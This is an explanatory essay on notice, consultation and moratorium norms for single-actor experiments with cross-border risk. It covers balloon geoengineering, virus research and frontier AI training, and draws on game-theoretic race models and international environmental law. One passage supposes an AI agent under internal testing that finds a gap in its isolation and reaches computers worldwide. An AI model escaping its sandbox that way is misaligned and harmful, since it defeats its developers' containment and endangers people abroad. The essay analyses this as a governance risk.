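# Notification and moratorium norms for high-risk AI experiments with cross-border effects

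## What single-actor experiments with cross-border effects are

A single-actor experiment is a test or research activity that one company, laboratory, funder or state can carry out without anyone else's resources or consent. It has cross-border effects when its consequences, or the risk of them, fall on people or systems in countries that did not authorise it. Examples include balloon flights that release reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and laboratory work that makes a virus more dangerous. Some work to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may also qualify.

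Two kinds of norms, or shared expectations of conduct, apply to such activities. A duty to notify requires the actor to tell others before it starts (advance notice) or to alert those at risk once something has gone wrong (emergency warning). A moratorium halts a defined activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Either norm can be legally binding or rest only on custom and reputation.

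### Three conditions

An activity belongs to the class if it meets three conditions:

1. One actor can pay for it and run it.
2. No international body has to approve it.
3. People elsewhere bear part of the risk.

An actor that buys equipment or rents computers on the open market meets the first condition, because the seller does not judge the experiment. A particle accelerator that twenty states fund together does not meet it, because the partners can refuse to pay. The second condition concerns only international approval. A national regulator may require a permit, but it answers to its own public, not to people across the border. The third condition requires only a risk of harm, so an activity can meet it even if nothing goes wrong.

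This last condition is the main argument for international rules. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists four reasons for states to handle an AI issue jointly: cross-border externalities (costs that fall on outsiders), firms moving to the laxest jurisdiction, differences in how well states can govern, and the need for national systems to work together.

### Some AI terms

A modern AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets or further adjusts those weights. The run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Laws and proposals often use a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

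Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, gives about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), and calls it the largest known run. Outsiders can reach such a figure without the developer's help:

FLOP ≈ number of chips × seconds of running time × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, so those hours could have yielded nearly 9×10^26 FLOP. The estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP implies that the chips ran at a little under 60% of their peak. Newer models may well have used more, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their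 most resource-intensive models.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or visiting websites. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released to the public.

Developers can release a model to different degrees. Most often they keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through a programming interface (API), as they did for 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI counted. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model.

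### Four cases

In September 2022, Andrew Lockley, then a researcher at University College London, and the company European Astrotech flew a balloon from Buckinghamshire that released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. The gas forms droplets that reflect sunlight. MIT Technology Review reported that the balloon hardware cost less than $1,000. The American start-up Make Sunsets works at a similar scale. Michigan Public's *Startups want to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight* (2024) describes the company's founders arriving at a Californian parking lot in an RV with balloons and tanks of helium and sulphur dioxide.

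These flights meet the first two conditions. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that no binding international rules cover geoengineering and that a UN treaty's de facto moratorium does not explicitly prohibit small commercial research. The third condition is harder to establish because, although stratospheric winds carry particles around the world, 400 grams is far too little to change anyone's weather. Lockley said he wanted to test a cheap, controllable, recoverable balloon, and MIT Technology Review noted that such balloons might one day be used in a deployment with many launches. So the flight meets the third condition only if the risk of a test includes the risk of what it makes possible.

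People tend to judge climate tests that way. SPICE, a British project, planned to pump plain water up a hose to a height of about one kilometre. Scientific American put the cost at $30,000. Water at that height endangers nobody abroad, but the plan was still controversial. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that the project gave up its field tests and kept to laboratory work and simulations.

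One well-equipped laboratory with an ordinary research grant can **make a dangerous virus**, and in general no international body has to agree. Live smallpox virus is an exception, because the World Health Organization reviews research at the two laboratories that hold it. A virus will very probably stay in the building but could start a pandemic if it got out, whereas the balloon's sulphur dioxide is certain to leave the site and almost certain to do no harm. To cover both experiments, the third condition has to include the chance of harm together with its size, because a rule based only on whether something physically crosses a border would apply to the balloon but not the virus.

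**A frontier training run** is an experiment that a few companies can pay for and no international body approves. Apart from its share of carbon emissions, the computation itself harms nobody abroad. The danger comes from the finished model, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how it might cross borders. Criminals anywhere could use a model to write malicious software or design dangerous chemicals, and accidents could have global consequences once people rely on AI in high-stakes settings. The paper also argues that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home, because people can reach AI products from other countries. All of these harms depend on later steps, such as release or theft of the weights. A training run therefore resembles the balloon flight in that most of the risk lies in what it leads to. But the later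 steps are quick and inexpensive once the model exists, whereas going from one balloon to a cooler planet would take an enormous programme.

**An internal test of AI agents** costs a small fraction of what training does, and any developer can run one without an outside body knowing. Whether the test meets the third condition depends on how well the developer has isolated it. An agent confined to an isolated machine can damage only that machine, but one that has internet access or finds a gap in its isolation can reach computers in any country within seconds. Such work is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled roughly every month. This case also increasingly overlaps with the previous one, because developers now train models partly by having them act as agents.

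### Where the word "experiment" stops fitting

A training run is an experiment in the sense that its developer cannot know beforehand exactly what the model will be able to do. Training runs are also how AI companies make their products. Stanford HAI counts 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, and attributes over 90% of that year's notable models to industry and one to academia. A company that updates a model every few weeks, with small and well-measured changes, is doing something closer to manufacturing. Novelty seems a sensible place to draw the line, so that "experiment" covers runs likely to produce abilities nobody has yet measured but not routine retraining.

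Releasing open weights meets all three conditions more clearly than most experiments do, even though it is not an experiment. One company decides, nobody abroad has to approve, and the model becomes available worldwide. Because the developer cannot recall the copies, objections need to come before the release, whereas a flawed test can be ended early. Internal deployment is also hard to classify, since a developer may describe months of daily use as neither a test nor a release.

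The choice of word matters because actors will exploit it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines legal rules that use a convenient term as a stand-in for their real purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which complied with the treaty's wording but kept much of the military advantage the ban was meant to remove. A company could similarly try to avoid a duty to give notice of AI "experiments" by calling its run product development. Stand-ins can still be useful, according to the article. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a crude substitute for "drive safely" but is much easier to follow and enforce. The article treats both "frontier AI" and compute thresholds as stand-ins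 that may stop working as the technology changes.

### What a frontier training run costs, and who can pay

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It calculated this in two ways, first by multiplying the 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and then by adding the cost of electricity to the depreciation of purchased chips over the run. Both methods gave the same median, but they use the same count of chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived largely from vague public statements by xAI. The estimate excludes salaries. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing the models it studied.

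The largest training runs of late 2026 probably cost more than half a billion dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Even on the lower figure, the Grok 4 run cost as much as the hardware for some 490,000 balloon flights like Lockley's. The gap is smaller for more ambitious climate work. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, has raised $75 million. That is about 15% of the cost of the Grok 4 run, and it has to fund the whole company.

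Few developers can spend at this level, but those few can do it many times over. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, in units of one H100 chip:

| Developer | Estimated capacity, December 2025 | Time to repeat the Grok 4 run on the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 6 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 6 days |
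| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 9 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 10 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 17 days |

The last column divides 246 million chip-hours by the capacity. No developer would use its whole fleet for one run, since it has customers to serve, but the column still shows how ordinary a run of that size has become. Spending figures support the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, enough for twelve runs at the Grok 4 price.

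Besides these five, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own vast numbers of chips and could train at this scale if they chose to. Chinese developers have less to spend. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But one of them, Moonshot, released a model with 2.8 trillion weights in 2026. According to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, there may eventually be six or more frontier developers, where many had foreseen two or three. A fair estimate for late 2026 is that five companies can clearly pay for a frontier run and perhaps five more could with effort.

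That small number helps anyone who wants to notify or restrain frontier developers, but the group above any fixed threshold grows quickly. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Abilities also spread to people who could never pay for the original run. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones in cyber skills by only six to seven months.

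The first condition also holds less firmly in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Anthropic rents some from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. A frontier developer can therefore act alone only as long as its suppliers don't object to what it is training, whereas nobody has comparable leverage over someone who needs only a balloon and a tank of gas.

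### From publication to ban

The possible responses to a single-actor experiment run from weak to strong.

| Response | What the actor must do | Who decides whether the activity goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Make its plans or results public | The actor |
| Advance notice | Inform particular others before it starts | The actor |
| Consultation | Discuss the activity with those at risk | The actor, after hearing them |
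| Prior consent | Wait until the affected party agrees | The affected party |
| Moratorium | Stop for a set time or until conditions are met | Nobody, until the halt ends |
| Ban | Stop for good | Nobody |

The large step on the scale is from consultation to prior consent, because from prior consent onwards the actor can no longer go ahead over others' objections. The measures up to consultation only give others information and a chance to argue. The table's order is approximate from prior consent onwards, because a six-month moratorium may restrict an actor much less than a consent rule with a neighbour who always refuses. The measures also combine, since a moratorium is hard to police unless actors report what they are doing. Emergency warning is not on the scale because it comes after the activity has started, and an actor may have to give it whichever rule applied beforehand.

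Suppose a developer is about to start a run twice the size of any before it. It could publish its plans, or it could send foreign governments the date and expected size some weeks ahead. Under a duty to consult, it would also have to answer their questions about safeguards. If prior consent were required, the developer would need to know which countries to ask, a problem the milder measures can avoid. A state that builds a dam knows which countries lie downstream, but the risks from a widely used AI model fall on practically every country, and giving each a veto would amount to a ban. A moratorium avoids this problem by stopping the activity for everyone, but somebody must define the activity and specify what would end the halt.

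### Lone actors and races

Two different situations can lead to an experiment that most people don't want. In the first, many actors could run the experiment and nearly all of them think it unwise, but one runs it anyway. Make Sunsets is close to this pattern, because anyone can get sulphur dioxide and balloons but few others have chosen to launch them. In the second, a race, several actors go ahead because each expects the others to. All of them might prefer a slower pace, but none wants to be the only one to slow down.

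A racer would stop if it could be sure that everyone else had stopped, but a lone actor would continue because it disagrees with the others about the merits. Advance notice gives a lone actor's critics time to persuade or obstruct it. In a race, notice may calm rivals who had feared something worse, or they may learn how far behind they are and hurry. Participants in a race all need reassurance at once for a moratorium to work, which requires some way of checking on each of them. With a lone actor, the others have already stopped, and the difficulty is making one party comply.

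Frontier AI currently looks more like a race. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that the geopolitical benefits of AI could make states reluctant to regulate it, and that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. Spending since then is consistent with a race. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This could change if the leading developers agreed to halt. A company that carried on because it thought the danger was exaggerated would then be a lone actor, and proof that its rivals had stopped would no longer be enough to make it stop.

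## Why one actor may go ahead when others would not

A lone actor may run an unwise experiment because of an honest mistake, without being selfish or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that people who all want the best for everyone will still do harmful things too often if any one of them can act without the rest. They called this the unilateralist's curse, and it arises because the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the value of acting.

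Auctions have the same problem. Bidders guess what an item is worth and the highest guess wins, so the winner often pays too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders thought the price too high.

Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was the greater danger. It is still unclear whether they were right.

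### The arithmetic of the curse

Suppose that N actors could each carry out an act whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V. Each actor estimates it with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, each actor has some probability p of wrongly arriving at a positive estimate. The act fails to happen only if all N avoid that mistake, which has probability (1 − p)^N. So:

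probability that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Let V be −1, and let the actors' errors be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor then wrongly goes ahead if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. If the same five actors, with the same errors, followed a majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the mistake together, and the chance would fall to about 3%.

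| Actors able to act alone | Chance that at least one does (V = −1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The result also depends on how bad the act is compared with the uncertainty about it. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 84% if V is −0.5 but only 11% if V is −2. The curse is therefore mostly a problem for acts that are moderately harmful and hard to judge, because well-meaning actors rarely support an obviously terrible idea.

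The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent. Real actors read the same papers and rely on similar tests, so they share some of their mistakes. If all five made the same error, they would behave like one actor, and the chance of the experiment going ahead would be 16% with or without a vote. If half the variance of each error is common to all five, someone acts about 41% of the time and a majority approves about 11% of the time. Shared mistakes weaken the curse, but they also make voting less effective against it.

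The reverse problem arises when any one actor can block something good. Suppose V is +1 and all five actors must agree. If each wrongly objects 16% of the time, the group loses a worthwhile act 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. A rule of prior consent has the same weakness if many countries have to agree.

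### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good, and know that others could do the same thing, should reduce how often they act alone by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

If the five actors in the example shared information and averaged their estimates, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to about 0.45, and they would wrongly go ahead only about 1% of the time. But talking takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists want advice on whether to publish a method for making a virus. People can also still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

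An actor can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone by setting a higher threshold for acting. It can ask whether the act would still look good if everyone else had judged it bad. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. Four actors who follow this rule go ahead with an act of value −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each acts on any positive estimate. They still carry out an act of value +1 about 94% of the time.

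*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common belief that the curse afflicts every group of agents, whatever their reasoning. The objection is right, but the correction requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are and to trust them to be equally careful. If one of the four ignores the threshold, the 9% rises to 21%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations in practice.

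Actors can keep their own opinions but defer to the group on whether to go ahead. In the model, even an arbitrary rule works, such as letting the tallest person choose. More practical rules are to obey existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, to imagine how it would go. The paper's example of a new group procedure is the pause in genetic research that American biologists agreed on in 1974.

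Obeying national law does not solve the problem when an experiment's effects cross borders. If every laboratory follows its own government's rules, the unilateralist's curse applies to the governments instead, and the government most optimistic about the experiment is the most likely to permit it.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider a vote among those able to carry out the act, but note that some people may be unable to because they thought it was a bad idea and never prepared for it. This seems a serious problem for AI. The companies that can train frontier models are those whose founders and investors thought it worth doing, so a vote among them would probably lean towards going ahead. A vote among everyone affected would avoid that bias, but would include many people who know little about it.

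The main objection to the principle is that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection by noting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. Past cases are also a poor guide to experiments that could do far more harm than anything on record.

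### When the actor is not mistaken

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone wants the same thing, an assumption Weitzman (2015) dropped in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. His example is cooling the planet with reflective particles, which by one estimate he cites would cost only about $8 billion a year. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions suffers from free riders, who leave the expense to others. Cooling the planet is so cheap that it has the opposite problem, which Weitzman called the "free-driver" problem, because the country that wants the most cooling can provide it and everyone else has to live with the result.

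Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling. If each may do as it likes, the world gets 10. Weitzman assumes that a country loses λ for each unit above what it wants and 1 − λ for each unit below. He suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that too much is three times as bad as too little, so λ is 3/4. The five countries' losses then add up to 25.5 at 10 units. The total is smallest at 1 unit, where it is 3.75.

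Weitzman proved that a simple voting rule reaches this best level. Raising the amount requires a share λ of the votes, here three quarters, and lowering it requires one quarter. In the example, a proposal to go from 1 unit to 2 fails with 60% of the votes, and a proposal to go down to 0 fails with 20%, so the amount stays at 1.

The proof requires every country to have the same λ. Weitzman calls the proposal naive and admits that he has no good answer to why countries would join. The country that wants 10 units loses most from the rule, and its participation matters most. More information would not help either, because that country wants more cooling than the others do and has not misjudged anything.

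### Races and the danger of knowing too much

Free drivers act whatever the others do, but developers in a race do not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offered an early formal model of AI races:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
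- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

The last quantity, e, is enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose. The formulas in the paper then give these chances of disaster:

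| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Suppose that capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so it stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can set its safety no higher than this without being overtaken. Close rivals who know each other's capabilities are therefore very dangerous. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of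 disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take precautions and weak ones gamble. A reckless team then wins only if every team is weak, which is less likely than two teams being close in capability. The exception is the last row, where enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot. Public knowledge is safer there because a leader who can see that it is ahead no longer needs to gamble.

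In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. For two states with scores k1 and k2, their formula is equivalent to:

probability that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k1 − k2)))

The parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52% chance of winning. At m = 6, the same lead gives it about 65%, and as m approaches infinity, the model becomes the earlier one. In the main simulation, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness helps because cutting corners gives a state little advantage, so neither side needs to take much risk to keep up. Disclosure therefore helps when the outcome of the race is uncertain, as in the early stages of research, but hurts when the rivals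 are bitter and a small lead is decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed that America was far behind. America built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The researchers argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. Sputnik showed the Americans a close rival's real ability, but this made them hurry, and they launched their own satellite four months later. These examples are not strong evidence. Under the model, we would expect America to slow down after it learned in 1961 that it was well ahead, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

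A further result is that both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This applies to AI developers if their internal tests are dangerous, since even a company in fifth place can cause an accident.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once, but AI developers make such choices continually and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

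The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average rate of disaster if both firms race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety can last.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the other firm is no longer a stable outcome, while holding back is.

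If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that breaks an understanding can now build up a lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. Openness makes the race safer here, the reverse of the main result in *Racing to the Precipice*, because the firms now have a pattern of restraint to protect. News that a rival is close, which would otherwise be a reason to hurry, lets each firm check that the other is keeping to the understanding.

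Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. That assumption is too optimistic for AI agents, which can do damage during internal testing.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that the threat of a renewed race can persuade competitors to stop early. But it warns that when a risk persists after everyone has stopped, a firm already exposed to it gains nothing by stopping unless continuing would increase the risk. Even a severe danger may therefore not slow the race if it is no longer growing.

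Some models are much more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) considers two states that could deploy a very powerful AI. If it goes wrong, both suffer the same loss D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected loss is therefore part of the payoff for going first and for coming second, so it cancels out when a state compares the two, and D deters neither state, however large it is.

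Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let a state's choice affect the risk and find that a pause can be in each state's own interest if the loss would be large enough. A pause is harder to achieve when capabilities are nearly equal, because each side is then most tempted to sprint. Tan's assumption is reasonable for the last moments of a race but not for the years before, when rivals still have time to respond to each other.

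Tan also shows how the curse can make a race worse. A developer that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first:

extra reason = D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

If a developer thinks it has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and its rival has an 80% chance, the benefit it sees in going first (the "saviour premium") is a tenth of the harm the disaster would do. The worse the disaster it fears, the more it wants to hurry. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right.

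### What notice and a moratorium can repair

Advance notice works best against the unilateralist's curse, because it gives an over-optimistic actor a chance to learn that others considered the same act and decided against it. The notice has to explain the actor's reasons, since others can judge little from a date and place alone, and it has to arrive early enough for them to reply. Notice does nothing to stop a free driver, who already knows that the others object.

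In a race, the effect of notice depends on what it reveals and to whom. Telling a close and hostile rival exactly how capable a new model is could speed up the race. Describing the precautions, or informing a body that keeps capability figures confidential, is less likely to do so. Notice can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the leader in a technology shares other discoveries with a laggard, which gives up the dangerous line of work in return. Whether both sides keep to the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is.

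A moratorium takes the decision away from the most eager actor and gives it to a group. This can restrain both mistaken actors and free drivers if they comply. The rule for ending the moratorium then matters a great deal. If any one of five parties can prolong it, a worthwhile experiment from the earlier example stays blocked 58% of the time, compared with 3% under majority vote. Weitzman's three-quarters rule is a compromise for cases where doing too much is worse than doing too little.

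In a race, a voluntary moratorium can help most in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of perceived risk, where it can move everyone from the worse stable outcome to the better one. If the firms think the risk is lower than that, they will want to race anyway, and only outside enforcement could stop them.

This model is the best available description of the few companies now at the frontier. They release AI models repeatedly and can study each other's products, but they see little of their rivals' unreleased work. Their leaders' public support in September 2026 for slowing down also fits a race better than the unilateralist's curse, because a unilateralist thinks going ahead is right. But such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence. The model also has only two firms, which both know the true level of risk. Real developers disagree about it, so any realistic account should include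 the saviour premium.

The curse better describes decisions that one actor can make alone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Restraint by most developers does little to prevent such a release, and the risk grows as more of them reach a given level of ability, as the first table shows. If ten developers could release such a model and each had a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance of a release would be 82%.

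## What international law already requires before a risky activity

Under international law, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory, including experiments, do not cause significant harm in other countries. This duty is customary law, meaning that states generally follow it and accept it as law, so it binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) gives the most detailed account of the duty. The commission is a body of legal experts that clarifies and develops international law for the UN. Its articles are not a treaty. Some restate customary international law, while others, such as a six-month limit for replies, go beyond it.

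The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) left open whether to turn the International Law Commission's articles into a treaty, and put the subject on the agenda for the session that starts in 2027. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* records the disagreement. Egypt's delegate wanted a binding convention, while the American delegate insisted on non-binding standards. Sierra Leone's delegate complained that delays were reinforcing the committee's image as a graveyard for the commission's work.

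### The steps in the draft articles

Suppose a company plans a chemical plant on a river that flows into another country. The articles call the country with the plant the "state of origin", and they set out these steps:

1. The company needs its government's permission before it starts, and again before any major change (Article 6).
2. The government bases its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The company may carry out the assessment, but the commission expects the government to appoint a body to evaluate it, and to accept responsibility for that body's conclusions (Article 7).
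3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government notifies the countries at risk and sends them the technical information behind it (Article 8).
4. Those countries have up to six months to respond, and the government may not decide on permission while it waits (Article 8).
5. Any of the countries can ask for consultations on how to prevent the harm (Article 9).
6. Once the plant is running, the countries keep exchanging relevant information (Article 12).
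7. The governments inform the people at risk, at home and abroad, and find out their views (Article 13).

If the consultations fail, the state of origin may still go ahead, but it must take the other countries' interests into account. The commission deliberately gave those countries no veto. It cited the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, in which Spain objected to a French hydroelectric scheme and the tribunal warned that an affected country could paralyse negotiations in bad faith. The articles therefore sit at the consultation level of the scale from publication to ban, though the waiting period makes them stricter than simple advance notice.

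Article 10 lists what the countries should weigh in their talks, including the size of the risk, the benefits of the activity, and whether the company could do it elsewhere or in another way. They should also weigh how strictly the affected country regulates comparable activities, so a government that does not regulate its own AI developers would have a weak case for demanding much of developers in another country.

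Under Article 11, a country that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk can document those grounds and ask the state of origin to reconsider whether it must notify. If the state of origin still thinks it has no duty to do so, it must explain why in writing. If the other country is not satisfied, the two must consult promptly. During those talks the state of origin must, on request, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and "where appropriate" suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the closest the articles come to a moratorium. Article 11 would be hard to use against a secret AI project, because outsiders can estimate the size of a training run but rarely have evidence of what the model might do.

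Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. The state must still provide as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and possible harm. For frontier AI, the exception would probably cover training methods and much of what a new model can do. Keeping these secret could avoid speeding up a race between closely matched, hostile rivals. But outsiders could not easily check whether the withheld information was vital, and a notice that omits a model's abilities may be too vague to help them judge the danger.

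### How courts built the duty

The duty began with a case about air pollution from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, the smelter released sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal made Canada responsible for the smelter's compliance and set rules for running it. The decision established that a state has duties concerning what private companies do. But it required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, which no one can provide before a disaster happens.

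The *Corfu Channel* case extended the principle beyond pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 men died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, never established who laid the mines, but it held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships. Under the ruling, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, and failing to warn of a known danger can itself be a breach. Later treaties made the duty to warn much more specific for nuclear accidents.

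In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment before industrial activity that may cause significant harm across a border. Each state decides what the assessment contains. Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river it shares with Argentina without first informing the joint river commission, although a 1975 treaty required it to. The court declared that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties but found no conclusive evidence that the one mill in operation had polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill kept running.

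In 2015 the ICJ decided two linked disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River, on their border, without an impact assessment, and argued that an emergency justified this. The court disagreed and held that Costa Rica had broken the law, although Nicaragua had not proved any significant damage. Nicaragua's dredging of the river had not needed an assessment because it posed no risk of significant harm.

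The judgment extended the duty from industrial projects to any activity with such a risk. It also required a state to first check whether there is a risk, carry out a full assessment if there is, and then notify and consult if the assessment confirms the risk. The weak point is that the state of origin does the preliminary check itself, so a government that checks carelessly, or does not want to find a risk, will not notify anyone.

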